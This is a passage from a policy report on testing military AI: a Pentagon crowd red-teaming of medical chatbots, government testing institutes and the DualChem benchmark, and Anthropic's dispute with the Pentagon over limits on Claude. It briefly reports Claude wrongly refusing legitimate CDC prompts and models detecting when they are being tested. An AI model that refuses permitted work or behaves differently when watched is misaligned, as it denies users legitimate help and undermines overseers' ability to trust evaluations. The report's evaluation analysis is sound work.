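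Examples of this work changing or stopping a project are hard to find. The European Defence Agency expected the recommendations to feed into a new version of its action plan on AI. According to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026), a forum of governments, companies and NATO discussed trustworthy AI in Tallinn in November 2025, including the need for good data and robust testing, and the agency planned a study of generative AI. The agency also describes the white paper as a foundation for the European Commission's broader work on AI, but that description comes from one of the working group's own annexes.

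### Crowd testing of medical chatbots

The Pentagon's AI office, the CDAO, sponsored an exercise in which a large group of people looked for faults in language models that military doctors might use. Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that specialises in evaluating algorithms, ran it with the Defense Health Agency, according to OrangeSlices AI's *CDAO Sponsors Crowdsourced AI Assurance Pilot in the Context of Military Medicine*.

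DefenseScoop's *Via genAI pilot, CDAO exposes 'biases that could impact the military's healthcare system'* (2025) reports that more than 200 people tested three popular models on summarising clinical notes and giving medical advice. The pilot's organisers hid the models' names and asked participants to invent patients instead of using real records. Participants reported more than 800 potential vulnerabilities and biases, some of them related to demographics. The Pentagon would say little more about the findings.

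Although the exercise was described as "crowdsourced", the participants were volunteer clinicians and health analysts who already worked in the military health system. For this job that was probably an advantage, because a military doctor is more likely than an AI researcher to notice that a chatbot has recommended the wrong dose. The outsiders were the people from Humane Intelligence who ran the exercise.

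A tester can look for demographic bias by changing one detail at a time. Suppose a doctor asks a chatbot what to do for a 50-year-old man with chest pain, then asks about a 50-year-old woman with identical symptoms. A single difference in the answers could be chance, but chance is a very unlikely explanation if the chatbot recommends emergency care in 90 of 100 runs for the man and only 70 of 100 for the woman.

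The figure of 800 is difficult to interpret. The Pentagon did not publicly define a "finding", so the total could include both a clumsy sentence and advice to give a lethal dose, and it may count the same fault several times. The figure also comes without the number of conversations the participants had with the models. Problems would have appeared in about one in ten conversations if there were 8,000, but only one in a hundred if there were 80,000. To rate the chatbots as reliable or unreliable, an official would need the number of conversations for each model and task.

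Even without it, organisers can use a crowd to estimate how many faults remain. They would split the testers into two groups that don't talk to each other, and count the distinct faults each group finds. Suppose the first group finds 60 faults and the second finds 50, and 30 of these are the same. The second group found half of the first group's faults, so it has probably found about half of all the faults there are, which makes 100 in total. In general, if the groups find *n*₁ and *n*₂ faults and have *m* in common, the estimated total is

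*N* ≈ *n*₁*n*₂ / *m*

Together the groups have found 80 distinct faults (60 + 50 − 30), so about 20 remain. Ecologists use the same method to estimate how many fish live in a lake. For software the estimate is usually too low, because both groups find the easy faults and miss the obscure ones. It is still much more informative than a count of the faults found, and takes only a little extra planning.

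The CDAO was writing a playbook so that other parts of the Pentagon could run similar exercises. Fox reported in *DoD to develop scalable genAI testing datasets* that it also planned to turn the results into repeatable test sets for later models. For example, if a doctor found that a model had left a penicillin allergy out of a summary, the testers could write 200 fictional records with an allergy in different places and measure how often each new model omits it.

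Nobody appears to have been required to act on the findings. Officials said in January 2025 that if the two uses counted as covered AI under the White House's 2024 memorandum, they would follow its required safeguards. President Trump replaced that memorandum in June 2026, so this promise has probably lapsed. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* recommends that the Pentagon run its own tests instead of relying on suppliers or one-off exercises, and that it set standard safety thresholds for buying AI. A threshold would make the doctors' work matter more, because a supplier whose model omitted too many allergies would lose the contract.

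### Government testing institutes

Governments have also set up permanent bodies to test advanced models. The American one began as the AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civilian agency, so its staff work for the government but are outside the armed forces.

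In November 2024 the institute began chairing the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the CDAO, the National Security Agency (NSA) and ten of the Department of Energy's laboratories among the first participants. By May 2026 more than ten agencies were taking part. Their job is to develop tests together, assess risks and try to make models misbehave.

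The taskforce's remit includes conventional military capabilities, but they are not among its announced priorities. In May 2026 leading American AI companies agreed to submit models for testing before release. NIST said the tests would focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models*. The government did not disclose the terms of the agreements or any restrictions that might follow a bad result.

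These tests mainly measure what a model could help a criminal or an enemy do. An army that wants to use the model needs to know how often the model makes mistakes on the army's own tasks. A model could refuse every request for help with nerve gas and still label a school as a barracks, so an official can't use a good result from TRAINS to approve a targeting tool.

The first test from the institute's partnership with the company Scale AI shows how different the two purposes are. DualChem, which Scale published in October 2026, has 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve a good or a bad purpose. Experts wrote or selected the questions, and people with doctoral-level knowledge reviewed them. Scale tested about 30 models, which answered about half of the questions correctly. The best model answered about 67% correctly. Models often answered even when they recognised that a question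 could be dangerous. They were no more likely to refuse when the risk was high and the benefit low, which surprised the researchers.

An army's chemical defence unit could use the DualChem questions to check whether a model is competent. For the unit, a high score would be reassuring, although the same score is worrying if the user is a terrorist. With 600 questions, the margin of error on a score near 50% is about four percentage points, so the gap between the typical model and the best is unlikely to be due to chance. A unit that cared about only one topic would have perhaps 60 questions and a margin of about 13 points, so it would need more questions.

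Scale and the institute worked under a research agreement that they announced in February 2025. Under such agreements, the government can contribute staff and facilities but does not pay the company. Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, told FedScoop that the government chose chemistry as the subject and must make the policy decisions itself. The company would be happy to build more such tests in any area the government cares about. A test of how well models summarise intelligence reports would be a good candidate, since the CDAO is on the institute's taskforce and the institute could ask it which mistakes matter.

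Outsiders now learn less about the institute's other work. In June 2026 the national cyber director told the institute to stop publishing reports on advanced models, according to Miller's *Federal AI Testing Body Limits Public Findings Amid National Security Concerns* (2026). The White House finished a voluntary framework for testing such models in August but did not release it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The NSA has a key role in the new programme, but its deputy director did not say which companies are taking part, according to DiMolfetta's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026).

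There is a fair case for some of this secrecy, because a report that explains how to get weapons advice out of a model would help the wrong people. The Pentagon can presumably still see the results through the taskforce, but university researchers can't check the methods, and allied ministries may have to rely on a conclusion without seeing the evidence. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that nobody should accept high-stakes AI outputs purely out of faith in an institution. The institute could partly meet this standard by publishing its methods and the number of trials while withholding the dangerous answers.

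Britain has a similar body, the AI Security Institute, in its science ministry. The government pays for it, and companies voluntarily give it access to models, often before release. When ministers renamed it from the AI Safety Institute in February 2025, they said it would work with the Ministry of Defence's research laboratory on the risks of the most capable models. It still publishes some of its results. But it is not one of the approvers listed in the Ministry of Defence's directive, so a team could get a targeting tool approved at the highest level without consulting it.

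Models also increasingly detect when someone is testing them, so good behaviour in any of these tests is weaker evidence of how they will behave in real use.

NATO's Data and AI Review Board began work in 2023 on a certification standard for responsible AI, but there is little public evidence of a finished standard that a tester could apply.

### What gets in the way

Security clearance limits both who can take part and what they can write. The European working group's paper is unclassified, so it covers wrong data and weak designs in general but not how any European weapon performed in trials. The Pentagon has long cleared selected outsiders to see secrets, including the Defense Science Board's advisers on the Patriot shootdowns, but their full report is still secret. The Department of Energy's laboratories in TRAINS are another source of cleared outsiders, since universities and companies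 run most of them and many of their scientists already have clearances.

People with security clearances tend to work on defence already. A ministry that invites only them will miss, for example, the university researcher who knows most about why image recognisers fail in snow. She could write the test without a clearance, and a cleared colleague could run it on the real system and give the ministry the results, though she might never see them.

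Even testers with security clearance may have too little data. The European Defence Agency's working group described military data as scarce, incomplete and often undisclosed, and said it can become obsolete when forces move to a new environment. Some testers have therefore created their own. The doctors in the Pentagon's exercise invented patients, and Liezenga and colleagues used newly filmed footage of tanks. Both kinds of data were good enough to reveal faults, but an invented patient may have a tidier record than a real one, and a tank on a training ground is easier to find than one whose crew is trying to hide it. The working group also recommended artificial data, provided that someone measures how realistic it is.

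European governments are also planning a shared defence data space. NetLaw's *Europe's Defence Data Space* describes it as a way for countries to share data now held in separate national and project systems, while each keeps control of its own. This might help a Dutch ministry test an image-recognition system on Italian images, but it would do little for a professor without access to the data space.

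Suppliers also have secrets, as the Air Force found with proprietary models. Companies have accepted pre-release testing, which is a partial remedy because a tester can question a model without seeing how it works inside. This is usually enough to measure an error rate, but it doesn't reveal whether the model learned the test questions during training, which could make its score much too high.

Testers can deal with this by keeping their tests secret. Fenkell told FedScoop that Scale withheld the data for DualChem because models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, meaning that they learn to do well on those particular questions. A secret test can still leak if testers send the questions to a computer that the supplier controls. For an important military test, the supplier should install the model on the government's computers, where the supplier can't record the questions.

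Conflicts of interest are harder to avoid, since the people who know most about military AI often sell it. The European Defence Agency's working group called for "product-neutral" evaluations. Yet its catalogue of tools has separate sections on products from Ansys and IABG, and each company had an employee in the group. The products may be excellent, and the agency presented them as examples, but a ministry should not treat their inclusion as an independent recommendation. Scale has a similar conflict, because it builds tests for governments and has also worked on military decision software.

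Disclosure has helped in the European case because the agency published every member's employer, so anyone can see the overlap. The Pentagon's medical exercise went further by hiding the models' names, so that a doctor who liked one company's chatbot could not favour it. The organisers should reveal the names to buyers after scoring, since a hospital can't avoid the worst of three models without knowing which it is. Members can also step aside from particular decisions. The first head of Maven could have explained the project to the National Academies' committee without helping to judge it.

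Finally, some of the best-qualified people don't want to do military work. In April 2018 more than 50 AI researchers announced a boycott of KAIST, a leading South Korean university that had opened an AI research centre with the arms maker Hanwha Systems. They called it off within days, after the university's president met their specific objection by promising that KAIST would not develop autonomous weapons without meaningful human control.

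A defence ministry could make similar promises about a testing project. Its contract could specify which system the academics will test, forbid the use of their work to extend the system's range or targets, and let them publish their methods. This would probably attract some people who would never agree to build a weapon. Others would still refuse, for a serious reason. A tester who discovers that a recogniser confuses buses with missile launchers may save a busload of people, but fixing the fault will also give the army a better weapon. Someone who thinks the weapon should not exist may reasonably prefer to leave the fault unfixed, at least if they expect the army to notice it and stop using the weapon. If the army will use the weapon anyway, the people on the bus would be better off if it were tested.

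## Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over autonomous weapons

Anthropic wanted to work with the American armed forces but refused to let them use its language model, Claude, for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon replied that a supplier has no right to set such limits, and in March 2026 it designated the company a risk to national security. At the time, the armed forces were reportedly using Claude to help choose targets in Iran.

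### From contract to court

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon received Claude Gov, a set of models made for national-security work, and in July its AI office signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. The usage policy for this work allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The policy prohibited only a few uses, including lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. These limits were in force when the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, after 18 months of vetting, cleared Anthropic to handle top-secret work.

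The limits existed only on paper. Anthropic couldn't see what officers asked Claude to do and had no technical means of stopping them.

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began negotiating over GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform for its staff, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two of them. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's January strategy then made "any lawful use" a standard term in AI contracts. On 24 February Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave him until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept the term. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without limits.

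Amodei refused on 26 February. Anthropic said the Pentagon's latest wording had "made virtually no progress" on either limit (Fortune, 2026). The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving departments such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase them out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with the company. On the morning of 4 March, Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, emailed Amodei, "I think we are very close here." The formal letter reached Anthropic the same day.

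Hegseth relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, which reached opposite results:

| | Section 3252 | Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk the law covers | An adversary may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system | Any person may sabotage or otherwise manipulate a product |
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
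| Early ruling | 26 March: blocked the designation for the time being | 8 April: refused to suspend the designation |
| Main ruling | 27 August: unlawful | 25 September: lawful, by two votes to one |

In California, Judge Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it, had given the company no chance to respond first, and had no evidence that Anthropic was a saboteur.

The judges in Washington applied a broader definition. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority accepted Anthropic's good intentions but considered them irrelevant, because the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why". The majority also held that Hegseth had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, rather than for its views on regulating AI. Judge Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress meant the law for subversive and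 deceptive acts, not for a contractor that openly enforces its terms. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, likewise argues that Congress had other threats in mind. Anthropic's lawyers say the examples legislators discussed were a Russian software company and two Chinese telecommunications firms.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. In late November, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court probably would. Until it does, the exclusion under the 2018 law stands. Neither court had to decide whether Claude is good enough to control a weapon.

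### An objection about reliability and an objection about rights

Anthropic's objection to fully autonomous weapons is mostly about performance. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote, "Frontier AI systems are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". He called partly autonomous weapons vital, thought fully autonomous ones might prove critical to national defence, and offered to work with the Pentagon to make the models more reliable. According to Amodei, the Pentagon did not accept the offer.

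The statement included no test results or error rate, and it did not say what Claude would be doing inside the weapon. Amodei had told the Pentagon more in private. In a detailed email on 15 January, he attributed the limits to Anthropic's understanding of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". But Lin's account of the emails contains conclusions but no measurements. A Pentagon tester would have had little evidence with which to check the claim.

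The claim was still probably right about most of the uses that worry people. In the crisis games, models gave unstable advice and were affected by irrelevant changes in wording. Kane and Chaudhry cite a benchmark on which leading models made up answers to between 27% and 85% of short factual questions, depending on the model. None of these tests involved a weapon, though, and a model that makes up facts may still be able to distinguish a drone from a bird.

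The larger problem is that "fully autonomous weapons" is a very broad category. It includes Claude deciding, with no human involved, the order in which a ship's guns fire at incoming drones a hundred miles from the nearest civilian. It also includes Claude choosing people to attack in a town, again with no human involved. Anthropic's limit forbids both, but the same evidence might well justify allowing the first and forbidding the second. The claim was also about the models of February 2026, and Anthropic has released newer ones since. A limit based on reliability should specify what test results would lift it.

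The objection to mass surveillance is different because better software would make the problem worse. Amodei gives the example of records of Americans' movements and web browsing, which the government can legally buy without a warrant. Each record reveals little, and until recently nobody had the time to combine them all. A reliable model could assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. Anthropic also had a smaller concern about reliability, warning that Claude might collect more about Americans than the user intended. But the main objection would remain even if testers proved that Claude never made that mistake.

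A defence body should therefore handle the two issues separately. Testers can investigate whether a model picks the right target, but they have no special expertise in deciding how much the state should know about its citizens. AI companies have none either, although they are free to refuse to sell.

### The Pentagon's case

The Pentagon argued that an elected government decides how the armed forces may use lawful tools. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Voters can remove a president who misuses AI, but not Anthropic's board. Congress and the courts already limit what the armed forces may do, and the Pentagon's own directive requires senior officials to review autonomous weapons. If eight suppliers each added their own conditions, an officer whose software combined several models would have to check several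 contracts before using it.

Anthropic accepted much of this. Amodei wrote that the department makes military decisions and may choose its suppliers, and he offered to help it switch to another one. He added that, as far as Anthropic knew, the two limits had not restricted the armed forces' use of its models. If so, the two sides were arguing mainly about who decides and what might happen later. The appeal to existing law is weaker on what might happen later, because the directive is a policy that the Pentagon can waive or rewrite, whereas it could not change the contract without Anthropic's agreement.

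Michael gave a more practical reason, saying that Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon at a meeting on 4 December 2025 that it would have to call them in real time for permission to cross one of their limits. If that is accurate, the Pentagon was right to reject the requirement, because a captain with 40 drones approaching can't wait for Anthropic to answer the phone. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy, and Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) denies that the company ever asked for one.

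Michael was also troubled that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's part in a military operation. According to press reports in the court record, the operation was the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Michael took the questioning as a sign that the company might one day make its software stop working. Anthropic suggested that there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection to Claude's use in the operation.

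The Pentagon's remaining argument was that a supplier's power over a model is itself a danger. Michael warned in a memorandum that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a war. This version of the argument failed. A deployed model stays the same until somebody replaces it, and Anthropic showed, without rebuttal from the government, that it cannot reach, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has it.

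The appeals court accepted a better version of the government's argument. The Pentagon will need newer versions of Claude over the next ten years, and Anthropic decides how to train each one. The government's lawyer told the judges there was a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Lawfare reported that the government also feared undisclosed guardrails that might put soldiers and civilians at risk. This fear is reasonable. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that Claude refused some of its prompts because the agency was using the commercial version. Anthropic helped fix the problem, but a similar refusal in combat could endanger people before anyone fixed it.

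Testing offers some protection. The Pentagon and its cloud providers evaluate every new Claude model, without Anthropic's supervision, before anyone uses it in operations. If a model followed 3,000 varied and legitimate orders without a refusal, the rule of three would put its rate of wrongful refusals below about one in a thousand, and software can run that many tests in an afternoon. Testing could still miss a refusal that only a rare situation triggers, but that is true of every supplier's models, including those whose makers accept all lawful uses. The government conceded in California that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box". The sensible response is to test every model and keep more than one supplier.

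Anthropic's lawyers also argued that a real saboteur would have signed the contract quietly, and that it was absurd for the government to call a product dangerous while insisting on using it for six more months. The government can fairly answer that depending on a supplier you distrust is what makes a supply chain risky. It is much harder to explain why a company that makes boots for the Army should have had to stop using Claude for its accounts.

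At the hearing, Judge Katsas described the Pentagon's concern: "The model is unpredictable." Anthropic had given much the same reason for keeping Claude out of autonomous weapons.

### What other suppliers accepted

On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon raised the number of advanced AI suppliers cleared for its most secret networks from one to eight. Kane and Chaudhry point out that it did not expand its capacity to evaluate models accordingly.

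The new suppliers presumably accepted "any lawful use", because Hegseth had ordered that term into every AI contract. He had told Amodei in February that other companies had never raised Anthropic's concerns. The details of their agreements are harder to establish. OpenAI announced a deal within hours of Anthropic's exclusion. In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei dismissed the deal's "safety layer" as "safety theater". The memo suggests the deal included some safeguards, but it is weak evidence of their quality because Amodei was an angry rival.

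Google, Meta and OpenAI all once banned military use of their models and later lifted the bans, according to the Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict*. Some employees of Google and OpenAI disagree with their companies and filed a brief supporting Anthropic in a personal capacity.

Anthropic's contract restricted what the customer could do. A supplier could instead place limits on the model itself, for example by training it to accept being shut down at any time and to fail a task rather than break a rule.

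A model that always accepts shutdown clearly benefits a commander. But a company has more influence over a battle if it trains its rules into the model than if it writes them into a contract, because nothing in the software would prevent the armed forces from breaking a contract. The Pentagon could probably object to trained-in rules too, if it disliked them, under the appeals court's broad reading of "manipulate".

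The other suppliers' consent is not evidence that their models are reliable enough for weapons. Amodei's claim was about all leading models. If he was right, the seven additional agreements changed who carries the risk without reducing the models' error rate.

### What each side knows

A developer knows how it trained a model and what it was trying to achieve. It has usually seen the model fail in many ways, both in its own tests and in customers' complaints, and can compare one version with the next. It may also know whether the test questions were in the training data. An outside tester can measure a model's errors but may not know where to look for the worst ones.

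The developer knows much less about the war. Anthropic couldn't see the Pentagon's prompts, and it would not normally know which sensor supplies the data, whether a separate device keeps the missile inside a safe area, what tricks the enemy uses, or how carefully officers check the output. It also can't easily tell how many mistakes soldiers would make without the model.

Neither the developer nor the military can judge the use alone. Suppose a developer has noticed that its model tends to favour whichever item comes first in a list, which seems like a minor flaw. A military tester knows that the drone's software lists vehicles by distance from the road, so the bus at the stop always comes first. Only someone who knows both facts can see that the system will tend to attack buses.

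A developer's warning is therefore most useful when it describes a specific way the system can fail. Calling a system "not reliable enough for autonomous weapons" is a judgment about the whole use, and it depends on facts that Anthropic could not know.

### Which way money bends the judgement

Most suppliers have a financial reason to say that their products work. Anthropic's refusal cost it the $200 million agreement, and the company gave the court evidence that it might lose hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars in contracts, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. A competitor that doubted its own model therefore had good reason to accept the work without disclosing its doubts.

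Self-interest can also make a supplier too cautious. If a weapon controlled by Claude bombed a school, the damage to Anthropic's reputation could cost it far more than the contract was worth. Its reputation for safety helps it recruit researchers and presumably wins it some customers. Michael accused the company of exploiting the negotiations for public relations. Anthropic said that giving up the limits would betray its founding purpose. With so much at stake, it may not look very hard for evidence that the limits are too strict.

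Anthropic's losses in the dispute are decent evidence that it meant what it said, but little evidence about whether it was right. An official should give a supplier's warning more weight when it goes against the supplier's interest, but should still test it.

### Recording a warning without giving a veto

Even the Pentagon expects suppliers to judge some dangers. In June, Michael said that AI companies must be "careful and thoughtful" about their models' potential as weapons (Stassis, 2026, *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation*). He was talking about hacking, but a company that can recognise when its model is too dangerous to release may also recognise when it is too unreliable to control a weapon.

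The Pentagon could require suppliers to put such warnings in writing. Each warning would state the model version, the task, the failure mode, the number of trials supporting the warning, and the result that would persuade the supplier to withdraw it. An official would attach the warning to the entry for that use in the inventory. Military testers would then have, say, two weeks to try to reproduce the fault on their own data, which they would not have to show the supplier. A named official would accept the warning, restrict the use, or reject the warning with written reasons.

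Suppose a supplier reports that its model misranks targets in 6% of lists with more than 50 vehicles and in 1% of shorter lists. The testers try 1,000 long lists. If they find about 60 errors, the official can limit the software to short lists. If they find none, the error rate is probably below about 0.3% by the rule of three, and the official can reasonably reject the warning.

Filing a warning would not block the military's use of the AI, and a commander in an emergency could go ahead and answer the warning afterwards. But if the use could kill people, someone more senior should have to sign any rejection of the warning, so that an official in a hurry can't just dismiss it. An objection like Anthropic's to mass surveillance would go to government lawyers and the congressional committees instead, because it contains nothing testers could measure.

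The contract could address the fear that the supplier will impose new red lines. The supplier would promise not to add limits to a version it had already delivered, and to give perhaps a year's notice before refusing to supply the next. It would keep the right to stop supplying new versions, and the armed forces would have time to find a replacement.

Suppliers might file hundreds of warnings to protect themselves from blame, and staff would learn to ignore them, as they reportedly ignored the alerts about old intelligence before the Minab strike. Requiring trials would discourage such filings. It would also have been awkward for Anthropic, because an official would have rejected "not reliable enough" and asked for a specific task and a measure of Claude's reliability at it. The Pentagon could then have run the same test on other suppliers' models to find out whether the problem was specific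 to Claude or common to language models.

None of this works if suppliers are afraid to report problems. Henderson warned that whoever replaces Anthropic will have to accept the defense secretary's demands or risk being called a threat to national security. The majority answered that Hegseth excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, which should reassure a company that signs the contract and then reports a fault. Michael's memorandum is less reassuring because it listed an executive's question about an operation among the reasons for the designation. The Pentagon could fix this by adding a simple clause to every AI contract stating that it will not hold a warning against the supplier.
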